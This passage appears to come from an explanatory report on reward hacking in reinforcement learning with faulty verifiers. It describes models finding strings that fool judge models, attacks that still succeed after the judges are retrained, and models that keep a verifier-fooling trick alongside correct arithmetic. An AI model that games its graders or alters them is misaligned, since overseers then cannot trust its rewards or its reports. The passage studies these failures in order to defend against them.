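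A repaired verifier also needs to be tested on new attacks. Gupta and Joshi describe researchers who searched for short strings that fooled a judge, then trained the judge to reject them. This training prevented every collapse caused by false acceptances in their experiments. But a new search found other strings that the repaired judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time, a weakness that testing only on the original strings would have missed.

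Another option is to change the verifier during training. If two verifiers take turns, a trick that fools only one earns half as much reward on average as an answer that both accept. This favors right answers when the model can find them, but the model still gains from the trick on questions it can't solve. Taking turns also doesn't reduce the reward for a trick that fools both verifiers.

Egashira and colleagues tested a favorable case, in which the faulty verifier took turns with a perfect one. Using the perfect verifier at every tenth step prevented most of the early plateaus, but they needed it at every second step to prevent the "python" collapse. Even then, the models usually kept the trick and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The faulty verifier then accepted every answer, so the useful training signal came from the perfect verifier's steps. With two imperfect verifiers,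 the second would have to reject the wrong answers that the first accepts.

Any grader, whether fixed, held-out or rotating, is external only while the model cannot alter it.
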